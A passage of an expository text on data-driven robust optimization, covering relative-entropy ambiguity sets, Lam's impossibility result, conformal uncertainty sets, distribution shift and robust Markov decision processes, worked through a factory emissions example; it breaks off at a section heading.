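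Whether the true distribution is in the ball does not depend on the plan. If it is, the prediction is high enough for all plans at once, including whichever one the optimizer picks after seeing the data. The bound is therefore the same however many plans there are.

To see that no predictor can do better, suppose another predictor gives a lower cost than $\hat c_r$ for some plan and some record $P'$. Let $P_0$ be the distribution in the ball around $P'$ with the highest expected cost. Move $P_0$ slightly toward $P'$, and then slightly toward the uniform distribution so that every outcome has positive probability. If both moves are small enough, the expected cost under the resulting distribution $P_2$ is still above the other predictor's cost, and $D(P'\|P_2) = r_2$ is strictly less than $r$. Now suppose $P_2$ is the true distribution. Because the other predictor is continuous, it predicts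 less than the true expected cost, and so disappoints, on every record close to $P'$. By the lower bound in Sanov's theorem, the probability of such records falls no faster than about $e^{-r_2N}$, which is too slow to meet the requirement because $r_2 < r$.

Van Parys and colleagues extend the result to prescriptors, which they rank by the predicted cost of the plan that each one picks.

### The order of the arguments

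Most earlier work on these ambiguity sets used the opposite order, $D(P\|\hat P_N) \le r$. The difference can be small when every outcome appears in the record. In the earlier example, with emissions of 95 on nine days and 105 on the tenth, the highest probability of a bad day at a radius of 0.1 is 26% with this order and 28% with the reverse.

The order matters more if emissions were 95 on all ten days. A bad day then has zero probability in the usual ball, but its probability can be as high as $1-e^{-0.1}$, or about 9.5%, in the reversed ball.

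The guarantee requires exactly this allowance, because an outcome with probability $q$ is missing from a record of $N$ days with probability $(1-q)^N$, which equals $e^{-rN}$ when $q = 1-e^{-r}$. If bad days have a true probability of 1%, a clean record of $N$ days has probability $0.99^N \approx e^{-0.01N}$, and the usual ball gives a prediction that is too low whenever this happens. Its probability of disappointment therefore can't decay at a rate of 0.1.

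### What the guarantee costs

The predictor's conservatism is the amount by which it exceeds the sample average. For small $r$, and if every outcome has occurred at least once,

$$\hat c_r(x,\hat P_N) \;\approx\; \text{sample average} + \sqrt{2r}\,\times\,\text{sample standard deviation of the cost}.$$

Quadrupling the decay rate therefore only doubles the conservatism. Plans with steadier recorded costs also get smaller additions. Van Parys and colleagues suggest that rules that add a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean are popular because they are close to optimal for small $r$ and easier to compute. In the example with one bad day in ten, the standard deviation is 3, so the formula adds 1.3 at $r = 0.1$. The exact addition is 1.8, so at this radius the approximation errs on the unsafe side.

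### What the theorem assumes

The samples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution. This excludes weather that persists from day to day, machinery that wears out, and plans that change the conditions the data came from. The list of $d$ outcomes must also be complete, because the ball allows for an outcome missing from the data only if the planner has listed it.

The rate describes the limit, so factors that grow more slowly than an exponential don't affect it, but they can matter a lot for a real record. With ten kinds of day and $r = 0.1$, the bound $(N+1)^d e^{-rN}$ drops below 5% only after about 680 days.

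If $r$ stays fixed, the required certainty rises as data accumulate. If the factory records 1,000 days, again with one bad day in ten, the ball is the same as for ten days and still adds 1.8 units, but the bound on the chance of disappointment is now below $10^{-37}$. A planner who accepts a 5% chance of disappointment would shrink the ball as data accumulate, and this theorem does not establish which ball is then best. Van Parys and colleagues cite earlier work on shrinking sets in which relative entropy and Pearson divergence, a measure based on squared differences, are both optimal.

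Finally, among predictors that don't disappoint too often, the theorem favors those that predict lower costs, whether or not they lead to plans with lower true costs.

### Data from a Markov chain

Dependence between days can make a record much less informative than one with the same number of independent days. Suppose the factory has hot and cool days, and each day has a 5% chance of differing from the one before. Then 60 recorded days estimate the share of hot days about as precisely as three independent days would.

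Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data*, apply a more general theory by Sutter and co-authors to data from a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. The planner records how often each state follows each other state. Let $\hat\pi_i$ be the share of the record spent in state $i$, and $\hat p_{ij}$ the observed frequency of moving from $i$ to $j$. The ambiguity set contains all chains with transition probabilities $p_{ij}$ for which

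$$\sum_i \hat\pi_i \sum_j \hat p_{ij}\log\frac{\hat p_{ij}}{p_{ij}} \;\le\; r.$$

This is the relative entropy between observed and hypothetical transitions, averaged over the states, with the observed frequencies again as the first argument. The disappointment decays at rate $r$ or faster, and this guarantee requires only a single sequence of dependent observations. The chain must have finitely many states and constant transition probabilities, and it must eventually visit every state.

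The worst case is harder to compute than with independent data, because the problem is nonconvex and has $d^2$ variables. Li and colleagues developed an algorithm that provably finds a stationary point, where no small change improves the objective to first order. This point may fall short of the true maximum, so the computed prediction can be lower than $\hat c_r$, and the guarantee for $\hat c_r$ does not carry over to it. A plan could then look safer than it is.

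Li and colleagues tested the method on a retailer that must decide which brands to stock when customers' next purchase depends on their last. One experiment used artificial data, for which the true expected loss was known exactly, with five customer groups and ten brands, and was repeated over 100 training sets. The other used purchases of five chocolate brands by 2,000 real customers, sorted into five groups by age, education and income. They compared their method with the sample average, a Wasserstein method for Markov chains, and the relative-entropy method for independent data, and report that it outperformed the existing robust models. The real data fit the theory only loosely, because they joined the purchase histories within each group end to end and treated the result as one chain, although one customer's last purchase does not influence the next customer's first.

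### Why robustness may not lower the true cost

*On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) seems to conflict with this. It compares the plan that minimizes the sample average cost with plans from regularized or distributionally robust methods that have a tuning parameter $\lambda$, such as the radius of a ball of distributions. The plans coincide at $\lambda = 0$, and $\lambda$ shrinks to zero as data accumulate. In large samples, no choice of $\lambda$ gives a better distribution of the optimality gap than the sample-average plan does, where the gap is the difference between the true expected cost of the chosen plan and that of the best plan.

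The reason is easiest to see with one decision variable. Near the best plan $x^*$, the cost curve is approximately a parabola with some curvature $h > 0$. The sample-average plan misses $x^*$ by about $Y/\sqrt N$, where $Y$ is a normal error with mean zero. Robustness shifts the plan by a further $\lambda k$, where $k$ is a constant. If $\lambda = a/\sqrt N$, the gap is approximately

$$\frac{h}{2N}\,(Y+ak)^2 \;=\; \frac{h}{2N}\,\big(Y^2 + 2akY + a^2k^2\big).$$

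The sample-average plan's gap has only the first term. The last term always adds to the gap. The middle term averages zero, because $Y$ is as likely to be positive as negative, so it only adds variability. If $Y$ has a variance of 1 and $ak = 1$, the shift doubles the average gap and triples its variance. If $\lambda$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$, robustness makes no difference to first order, and if $\lambda$ shrinks more slowly, the gap becomes much larger.

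Lam states the result as second-order stochastic dominance, which means that for any penalty that rises with the gap at a constant or increasing rate, the limiting expected penalty is no higher for the sample-average plan. Regularization, which adds a penalty term to the objective, can reduce the average gap, but this reduction is of order $1/N^2$, while the gap is of order $1/N$.

The theorem assumes a smooth problem, a fixed number of decision variables and a large sample. It extends to constrained problems if the constraints are known exactly and the same ones remain active. A further condition on curvature excludes linear problems such as the factory's. The theorem therefore does not rule out that robust methods can lower the true cost when data are scarce, and it does not apply when the constraints come from data.

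Lam's result is compatible with that of Van Parys and colleagues because Lam's concerns true costs and theirs concerns predictions. In the example with ten equally good plans, the sample average leads to an optimal decision, since all the plans have the same true cost, but its prediction is too low 99.9% of the time. Adding the whole range of possible losses to every predicted cost would ensure that the prediction is never too low, without changing the decision. A limit on disappointment therefore restricts the predictions but not the choice of plan, and $\hat c_r$ is the lowest prediction that meets the limit.

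(Li and colleagues describe their plan as having the lowest true expected loss among all plans whose disappointment decays fast enough. This can't be right as worded, because the sample-average plan with a large constant added also qualifies, and its true loss can be lower.)

The two theorems also differ in how they treat the radius. Lam's theorem does not cover a fixed $r$, but fixing $r$ does not improve the true cost either. The robust plan then generally converges to a plan other than $x^*$ as the data grow.

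### Mixing the sample average with the worst case

A planner who finds the worst case too pessimistic can give it less weight. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, study plans that minimize

$$(1-\theta)\,\mathbb E_{\hat P_N}[\ell(x,u)] + \theta \sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb E_P[\ell(x,u)], \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 1.$$

With $\theta = 0$ the planner optimizes against $\hat P_N$ alone, and with $\theta = 1$ the method is ordinary distributionally robust optimization. In between, the method is still distributionally robust, but each distribution in its ambiguity set is a mixture of $\hat P_N$ and a member of $\mathcal P$. For a linear loss and a type-1 Wasserstein ball on an unbounded space, the mixture has the same effect as multiplying the radius by $\theta$. With moment sets the effect is new, because a moment set does not normally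 shrink to the true distribution as data accumulate, whereas the set of mixtures can if $\theta$ falls to zero.

Under mild conditions, Tsang and Shehadeh prove that some $\theta$ makes the optimal predicted cost an unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable cost. They also show that small values of $\theta$ need not increase the variance of the estimate by much. They cite an earlier study of disaster relief in which a mixed plan was less conservative than the robust plan and performed better after the disaster than the sample-average plan.

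An unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable cost does not fully remove the optimizer's curse. The chosen plan usually costs somewhat more than the best one, so the estimate is still too low on average for the plan the factory will carry out. Even a prediction that is right on average can be too low half the time, which may be acceptable for a budget forecast but is a poor basis for certifying that a plan respects a safety limit.

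### Predictions that decide whether a plan passes

Adding a constant to every predicted cost leaves the decision unchanged, but adding one to every predicted emission level can change the decision because it affects which plans pass. With one bad day in ten, the sample average is 96, so the factory could increase output by 4.2% before the average reached 100. The robust prediction with $r = 0.1$ is 97.8, which leaves room for an increase of only 2.2%.

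In return, if a plan passes only when its robust prediction is at most 100, the probability that the optimizer ends up with a plan whose true average exceeds 100 is at most $(N+1)^d e^{-rN}$, however many plans it searches. To limit the frequency of violations instead of average emissions, the planner can set the loss to 1 on days above the limit and 0 on all others. The prediction is then an upper estimate of the probability of a violation, and it stays above zero even if the record contains no violations, provided that the listed outcomes include one.

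The bound limits how often the procedure passes an unsafe plan, not the share of passed plans that are unsafe. If all ten candidate plans really emit 101, any plan that passes is unsafe, although a long enough record makes it rare for any to pass.

The certificate also does not show how much output the factory gave up. The certified emission level of a plan that produces 10 units can be as reliable as that of a plan that produces 48, and a factory that shuts down can certify zero emissions without any data.

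## Calibrating uncertainty sets from data

Most of the factory's plans so far have used sets of a stated size, such as rates within 0.2 of their nominal value or a Wasserstein radius of 0.1. Calibrating a set means choosing its size from data so that it has a known coverage, which is the probability that it contains what the planner wants it to.

An uncertainty set can be built to contain a parameter, a future outcome or a whole distribution, and the choice greatly affects how large the set must be. The factory's 60 daily measurements of a rate have a standard deviation of 0.1. An interval extending 0.025 on either side of their average contains the long-run mean rate with about 95% probability, but it contains the rate on only about 20% of individual days. It therefore suits a limit on yearly emissions but is far too small for a limit that applies every day.

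### Tests, concentration inequalities and cross-validation

Any statistical test can supply a set, because the planner can keep every value or distribution that the test does not reject. If the test wrongly rejects the truth at most 5% of the time, the set contains the truth with a probability of at least 95%. For a future outcome with $d$ components, the classical set is an ellipsoid,

$$(u-\hat\mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}(u-\hat\mu) \le \chi^2_{d,\,1-\alpha},$$

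where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are the estimated mean and covariance, $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of a miss, and the right-hand side is a quantile of the chi-squared distribution. For two uncorrelated rates with equal variances and $\alpha = 5\%$, this is a circle with a radius of 2.45 standard deviations. The coverage is correct only if the outcomes are normally distributed and the sample is large.

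A Wasserstein ball needs a radius large enough to reach the true distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn take this radius from a concentration inequality, a bound on the probability that the recorded distribution is far from the true one. If the data have $m$ components and extreme values are rare enough, then for any radius $r \le 1$,

$$\Pr\big(W_1(P,\hat P_N) \ge r\big) \;\le\; c_1 \exp\!\big(-c_2 N r^{\max\{m,2\}}\big),$$

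with constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ that do not depend on $N$. (The case $m=2$ needs a slightly more complicated formula.) Setting the right-hand side equal to the accepted error probability $\beta$ gives, for large enough $N$,

$$r = \left(\frac{\log(c_1/\beta)}{c_2N}\right)^{1/\max\{m,2\}}.$$

Raising the confidence level requires little extra data, because $\beta$ enters only through a logarithm. The amount of data needed to shrink the radius rises steeply with dimension. Halving the radius takes four times as much data in one dimension and 1,024 times as much in ten.

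Better constants would not remove this problem. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Comparing volumes shows that, wherever 1,000 recorded points lie, at least half of the cube is more than 0.42 away from all of them. Turning the empirical distribution into the true one therefore means moving at least half of the probability that far, so the Wasserstein distance between them is at least 0.21. With a million recorded points, it is still at least 0.10.

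Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give three reasons why this radius leads to overly cautious plans. The known constants are larger than necessary, the formula does not depend on the observed data values, and the predicted loss can be at least as high as the true expected loss even when the true distribution lies outside the ball. The last reason matters more in high dimensions. For example, the expected value of a linear loss depends only on the mean, and the error in estimating the mean shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ in any dimension.

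In practice, they advise choosing the radius by bootstrapping (resampling the record) or cross-validation. In cross-validation, the planner sets aside part of the record, solves the problem on the rest for several radii, and keeps the radius whose plan does best on the part set aside. This adapts to the loss and can justify a much smaller radius, but it does not guarantee coverage. The chosen radius also tends to look better than it is, for the same reason the chosen plan does.

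### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik introduced in 1998, guarantees coverage for a future outcome without assuming any particular distribution, and the guarantee does not weaken as the dimension grows. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Divide the record into a training part and a calibration part, and fit any predictor to the training part. For the factory, it might predict a day's emission rates $u$ from the weather forecast $v$.
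2. Choose a score $s(v,u)$ that measures how badly an outcome fits the prediction, such as the distance between the actual and predicted rates. Compute the score of each of the $n$ calibration days.
3. Let $R$ be the score of rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new day with forecast $v$, use the uncertainty set $\mathcal U(v) = \{u : s(v,u) \le R\}$.

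With 99 calibration days and $\alpha = 0.05$, the rank is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so $R$ is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.18, the set is a circle of radius 0.18 around the new day's predicted rates.

The proof needs only one assumption, that the calibration days and the new day are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of these $n+1$ days is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition. The predictor and the score depend only on the training part, so the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, the new day's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$. It is at most $R$ exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank is at most $k$. Therefore

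$$\Pr\big(u \in \mathcal U(v)\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Without ties among the scores, the coverage exceeds $1-\alpha$ by less than $1/(n+1)$, and ties can only raise it. A bad predictor makes the scores and the set larger but does not reduce the coverage.

The length of the record limits how small $\alpha$ can be, because the rank $k$ can't exceed $n$. A 5% chance of a miss requires at least 19 calibration days, 1% requires 99, and one in a million requires 999,999. With fewer days, the only set with guaranteed coverage is the one that contains every outcome.

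The guarantee also averages over all the calibration records the factory might have collected. A set built from a particular record of 99 days has a 44% chance of coverage below 95%, and a 2.5% chance of coverage below 90%. A planner who wants more confidence in the one record they have can use a higher rank. Using the 98th smallest score reduces the chance of coverage below 95% from 44% to 4%.

### From coverage to a safe decision

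Suppose the solver finds a plan $\hat x$ that satisfies $g(\hat x,u) \le b$ for every $u$ in $\mathcal U(v)$. The plan can then break the limit only if the outcome falls outside the set, so

$$\Pr\big(g(\hat x,u) > b\big) \;\le\; \Pr\big(u \notin \mathcal U(v)\big) \;\le\; \alpha.$$

As with the balls of distributions, the bound holds even though the solver optimized the plan against that same set. If there are several constraints, the bound applies to the probability of violating at least one of them.

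The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since many outcomes outside the set do not break the limit. Suppose the factory's two rates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the calibration record is long. The circle with 95% coverage has a radius of 0.245, and the best plan against it produces 46.0 units. That plan breaks the limit on only 0.7% of days, although the planner would have accepted 5%. A plan that broke the limit on 5% of days could produce 47.3 units.

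The excess protection grows with the number of uncertain rates. With ten processes, a sphere with 95% coverage has a radius of 4.28 standard deviations, and the plan breaks the limit on about one day in 100,000. The sphere protects against large errors in every direction, but only errors in one direction can violate a linear constraint.

The planner needs the set to find the plan, so they can't use the plan's emissions on each day as the score. If they knew the plan in advance and could use this score, the set would be a half-plane and the violation probability would be almost exactly 5%.

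### Ellipsoids without normality

Johnstone and Cox (2021), in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, keep the classical ellipsoid but calibrate its size. Their score is the Mahalanobis distance, the square root of the left-hand side of the ellipsoid formula, and the calibration data determine the cutoff in place of the chi-squared quantile. (They describe the cutoff as the "largest" score of the given rank. Read literally, the 95th largest of 99 scores would give a set with 5% coverage, but their later formula counts from the smallest.)

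The simulations minimized the cost of a purchase divided among 2 or 10 items with random prices. They used records of 100 to 2,500 observations, both normal and heavier-tailed prices, and values of $\alpha$ from 5% to 50%. Each experiment ran 100 times. The conformal ellipsoids had coverage much closer to the target than the ellipsoids that assume normality.

However, the two kinds of ellipsoid produced plans that did about equally well when Johnstone and Cox compared the cost that each plan exceeds only a share $\alpha$ of the time. In two of three price scenarios, a plan that ignored uncertainty did better than both.

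They do not explain this puzzling result. If two prices are independent with the same normal distribution, splitting the purchase evenly lowers the 95th percentile of the average price paid from 1.64 to 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so a robust plan should be close to an even split. Whatever the explanation, the experiments give no evidence that accurate coverage alone leads to better plans.

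### Prediction sets built for the decision

The excess protection comes from the shape of the set, and a set shaped for the decision can avoid it. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) considers a decision maker who sees information $v$, takes an action $a(v)$, and wants a guaranteed utility $\nu(v)$ that is as high as possible on average. The action's actual utility must reach $\nu(v)$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The paper proves that an optimal policy can always take the form of robust optimization over a prediction set with coverage $1-\alpha$, choosing the action with the highest worst-case utility in the set.

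The main idea of the proof is to start with any policy that meets the requirement and let the set for $v$ contain every outcome in which $a(v)$ achieves at least $\nu(v)$. By assumption, the actual outcome is in this set with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The worst outcome in the set still gives $a(v)$ a utility of at least $\nu(v)$, so the best worst case over all actions is also at least $\nu(v)$. In the factory example, this set is the half-plane of rates at which the plan stays within the limit.

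Risk-averse calibration estimates the optimal sets from a model's predicted probabilities, then uses calibration data to tune a single number that controls the coverage. The guarantee holds even if the predicted probabilities are wrong, although the guaranteed utility may then be low.

They tested it on chest X-rays, with four possible conditions and four possible actions. They drew up the utilities with AI assistance, and some of them were as follows.

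| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

Suppose the model gives a patient a 70% chance of being healthy and a 30% chance of having COVID-19. Doing nothing has the highest expected utility, at 7, compared with 5.2 for more tests. But if the prediction set contains both conditions, the worst-case utility is 0 for doing nothing and 4 for more tests, so the robust choice is to test.

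In the experiment, the policy that maximized expected utility took no action in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. Risk-averse calibration with $\alpha = 2\%$ reduced this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In a second experiment, on movie recommendations, risk-averse calibration recommended 75% fewer movies that the user had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and average utility fell by 15%.

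### Learning the shape of a polyhedron

Chen, Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization*, learn a shape for outcomes that are continuous, such as emission rates. With $\hat u$ as the predicted outcome, their score is

$$s(v,u) = \max_{j=1,\dots,K}\; w_j^\top(u-\hat u) + b_j,$$

so the set is a polyhedron with at most $K$ faces. An algorithm adjusts the directions $w_j$ and offsets $b_j$ to minimize the average worst-case cost of the robust decisions on a learning dataset. It then keeps the shape and computes a new cutoff $R$ from separate calibration data.

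The experiments tested the method on the heating and cooling loads of buildings, with a coverage target of 90%. The table gives averages over 80 random splits of the data. Regret is the difference between a decision's actual cost and the cost of the best decision in hindsight.

| Uncertainty set | Coverage | Area | Worst-case cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal box | 90.7% | 0.87 | 0.386 | 0.038 |
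| Conformal circle | 90.5% | 0.88 | 0.339 | 0.076 |
| Union of circles around simulated outcomes | 90.6% | 0.44 | 0.302 | 0.050 |
| Learned polyhedron, same data for shape and cutoff | 89.4% | 1.09 | 0.231 | 0.056 |
| Learned polyhedron, fresh data for cutoff | 90.0% | 1.15 | 0.236 | 0.056 |

The learned polyhedron has the largest area of all the sets but the lowest worst-case cost of those with a coverage guarantee. It is large in directions that hardly affect the cost, so a smaller set is not necessarily less conservative.

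The box has the highest worst-case cost but the lowest regret, so learning the shape improved the guarantee without improving the typical result. Learning the shape took about 14 minutes per run, while the box took less than a hundredth of a second.

### Coverage is an average over cases

An uncertainty set can have 95% coverage overall and still fail often in the cases that matter most. For example, if 10% of days are hot, a set that covers every outcome on cool days but only half the outcomes on hot days has 95% coverage overall.

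Optimizing the sets can create such gaps. In the theory of Kiyani and colleagues, the optimal sets divide coverage among cases to maximize the average guaranteed utility, subject only to the overall coverage target. Cases in which coverage would greatly reduce utility therefore receive less coverage, and these may be the dangerous ones.

Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the right coverage for every individual case from a finite record, but a planner can guarantee it for a few groups chosen in advance, for example by calibrating hot and cool days separately. Each group needs its own calibration record of at least 19 days for $\alpha = 5\%$.

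The same problem arises if a system acts only when acting seems safe. If it acts in 10% of cases and can cause a violation only by acting, it can violate the constraint in half of those cases and still meet an overall limit of 5%. Kiyani and colleagues leave per-action guarantees to future work.

### Choosing the set on the calibration data

The solver can choose any plan that is safe for the whole set, but the score must be chosen without using the calibration data that determine the cutoff. A score chosen from those data could be 0 for every outcome in the calibration record and 1 for all others. The 95th smallest of the 99 calibration scores would then be 0, so the set would contain only the recorded outcomes and have zero coverage if outcomes are continuous.

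Chen and colleagues adapt an argument by Barber and colleagues (2023) to bound the damage. When the same data determine the shape and the cutoff,

$$\Pr\big(u \in \mathcal U(v)\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^n d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the scores and their distribution after calibration day $i$ and the new day trade places. If the score does not depend on the calibration data, every $d_i$ is zero.

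Using fresh calibration data restores the full guarantee, because the set's shape is then fixed before the cutoff is chosen. In the building experiment, this raised coverage from 89.4% to 90.0% and barely changed the worst-case cost. Reusing the data had little effect there because the algorithm fitted only a few numbers to 160 observations. In a simulation with four-dimensional outcomes, however, reuse pushed coverage below the target.

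Johnstone and Cox may have made a mild version of this mistake. They recommend estimating the ellipsoid's covariance from the training data, but their final formula estimates it from the calibration data, which the coverage proof does not allow.

A planner with too little data for another split can instead choose from a short list of candidate sets. If each of ten sets has at most a 0.5% chance of a miss, the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%, so the planner may choose among them in any way. Calibrating each set to 0.5% requires at least 199 calibration days.

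### Decisions that change the outcomes

Exchangeability also fails if the plan itself affects the uncertain data. Suppose the factory collected its data at an output of 40 units, when both processes had the same rate. This rate averaged 2 and was at most 2.1 on 95% of days, so the robust plan is to produce $100/2.1 = 47.6$ units. But if the machinery runs hotter at higher output, and each extra unit raises the rate by 0.01, the robust plan raises it by 0.076. If the rates are normally distributed, the factory then breaks the limit on 35% of days instead of 5%.

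An optimizer makes this kind of failure more likely because it tends to choose plans unlike those in the record. Checking the calibration data does not reveal the problem, because the data are accurate for the old plan.

### Repairs for distribution shift

Repairs replace exchangeability with an assumption about how new cases differ from old ones. The mildest assumption is that only the mix of cases changes. Kiyani and colleagues note that their framework extends to guarantees for each of several groups. If hot and cool days each have 95% coverage, so does any mixture of them, and the planner doesn't need to know how many hot days to expect. This works only if future hot days resemble those in the record.

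If the planner knows the new mix of hot and cool days, reweighting the record is enough. If hot days rise from 10% to 30% of all days, then when the planner ranks the scores, each recorded hot day should count three times as much as before and each cool day about 0.78 times as much.

Other repairs allow the outcomes themselves to change by a limited amount. If the old and new distributions differ by at most $\rho$ in total variation distance, no event's probability rises by more than $\rho$, so calibrating for a miss probability of $\alpha-\rho$ is enough. With 99 calibration days, $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\rho = 2\%$, the planner takes the 97th smallest score instead of the 95th. If all the scores may also rise by up to $\delta$, the planner adds $\delta$ to the cutoff. The planner can't estimate $\rho$ or $\delta$ from the calibration record, because it contains no data from after the change.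 If $\rho$ is as large as $\alpha$, the method can't give a useful set.

It is also possible to adjust the cutoff during use. Let $R_t$ be the cutoff on day $t$, and let $m_t$ be 1 if that day's outcome falls outside the set and 0 otherwise. The planner then sets

$$R_{t+1} = R_t + \eta\,(m_t-\alpha),$$

so the set grows after a miss and shrinks slightly after each success. Adding up these changes over $T$ days gives

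$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T m_t = \alpha + \frac{R_{T+1}-R_1}{\eta T}.$$

If no score can exceed $B$, the cutoff never rises above $B+\eta$, because no misses occur once it reaches $B$. If the cutoff also starts at zero or higher, the share of misses over $T$ days is at most $\alpha + (B+\eta)/(\eta T)$. For $B = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, this bound is 6% after 1,100 days.

This result needs no assumption about the distribution, and it holds even if the plans change the outcomes. However, it limits only the long-run frequency of misses. The method adjusts after misses occur, so it is unsuitable if a single violation would be a disaster.

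The factory could likewise collect new data after each change of plan. Data collected at an output of 47.6 units would lead to a plan of 46.0, and further rounds would converge to 46.2. But the factory would break the limit on about a third of days during the first round.

If engineers know that each extra unit raises the rate by at most 0.01, the planner can avoid those violations by building the effect into the uncertainty set. The constraint becomes

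$$x\,\big(2.1 + 0.01\,(x-40)\big) \le 100$$

for outputs $x$ of at least 40 units, and the solution is again 46.2 units. The original record can't show whether 0.01 is right, because all of its data come from a single output level. That number has to come from tests at other levels or from knowledge of the machinery.

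## Robust planning over many steps

So far, the factory has chosen each plan once. If it also decides every month whether to service its machines, each decision changes the situation it faces the next month. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state $s$, such as how worn the machines are, and the planner takes an action $a$. The system then moves to a state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, and the planner earns a reward $r(s,a,s')$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The planner wants the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

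Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected total from state $s$ onward. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Dynamic programming solves this equation by starting at the last step and working backward. If there is no last step, the planner can start from any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, since each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

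Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, warn that optimal policies may be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are often poor estimates. They and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, a report that became a journal article in 2005, developed a robust version. It gives each state and action an uncertainty set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities, and the robust Bellman equation is

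$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The inner minimum is often easy to compute. With a total variation ball, for example, the planner just moves probability from the best next states to the worst one.

### Why separate worst cases make dynamic programming work

The robust equation takes the worst case separately for each state and action. This is correct if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the probabilities for one state and action can take any value in their set regardless of the probabilities for the others.

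Take a plan with two steps that must both succeed, with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$. If these can vary independently,

$$\min_{q_1,q_2}\, q_1q_2 \;=\; \min_{q_1} q_1 \,\times\, \min_{q_2} q_2.$$

The planner can find the worst case for the second step, store it as the value of the state in between, and use it when working on the first step. Iyengar's proof extends this to any number of steps. The worst case for the later steps can move inside the expectation over the current step because the choice of worst case at one step doesn't restrict the choice at any other.

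Now suppose that a single unknown number $t$, between 0.1 and 0.3, affects both steps. The first step fails with probability $t$ and the second with probability $0.4 - t$, perhaps because two machines share a batch of faulty parts in unknown proportions. The plan succeeds with probability

$$(1-t)(0.6+t) = 0.6 + 0.4t - t^2,$$

which is 0.63 at both ends of the range and 0.64 in the middle. The true worst case is therefore 0.63, and the uncertainty about $t$ hardly matters. The rectangular calculation uses $t = 0.3$ for the first step and $t = 0.1$ for the second, so both steps fail with probability 0.3, and the result is $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$.

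The rectangular value is still a sound bound, because the enlarged set contains every model in the original one. But it can lead to a worse decision. If another plan succeeds with a known probability of 0.55, a planner who trusts the rectangular value will choose that plan and give up at least eight percentage points of success probability. A safety rule that demands 60% success would reject the original plan, even though the plan meets that requirement for every possible $t$. The ratio between the two values also grows with the number of steps. The true worst case is about 1.3 times the rectangular value for one pair of steps, and 3.5 times for five such pairs in a row (9.9% against 2.8%).

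For a plan fixed in advance, ignoring links between the errors in separate constraints made no difference. Here both steps affect the same number, so it matters whether their errors can occur together.

Iyengar gives an example in which the distortion can be even larger. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its exact color. The probability of red is 1/3 whatever the proportions are. But a rectangular set allows the proportions to differ between the two stages. If the first stage assumes no blue balls, the probability that the ball is not green is 1/3. If the second assumes 60 blue balls, the probability that a ball that is not green is red is also 1/3. Multiplying the two gives a probability of red of 1/9. If the first stage instead assumes 60 blue balls and the second assumes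 none, the calculated probability is 1.

### Repeated visits and the value of memory

A rectangular set can also let the probabilities change between visits to the same state. Iyengar considers this reasonable for road traffic, where conditions may shift before a driver returns to the same junction, but doubtful for data networks, where traffic returns much sooner. This makes no difference if the policy's choice depends only on the current state, because the same probabilities are then the most harmful on every visit. But ignoring links between the probabilities in different states can still make the rectangular value too low, as it does in the two-step example, which has no choices and no repeated states.

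If the probabilities are unknown but fixed, a policy with memory can learn them. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one of two actions always leads to a reward of 1 and the other always leads to no reward, but the planner does not know which is which. After each attempt, the system returns to the start. Without memory, the best policy is to toss a coin every time, which guarantees an expected total of 2.37 when $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy that tosses a coin once, then repeats the action if it worked and switches if it did not, guarantees 4.29, close to the 4.74 available to a planner who knows the right action.

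This set contains only two models. Suppose the planner fills in the gap between them, so that the first action may work with any probability $p$ and the second with probability $1-p$. The best guarantee then drops to 2.37, even with memory, because at $p = 1/2$ there is nothing useful to learn. Filling in the cross to make a diamond did not change the plan under the factory's linear constraints, but in a problem with learning, a planner who makes a set convex to simplify computation may lose almost half the guaranteed value.

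### State-wise sets and shared factors

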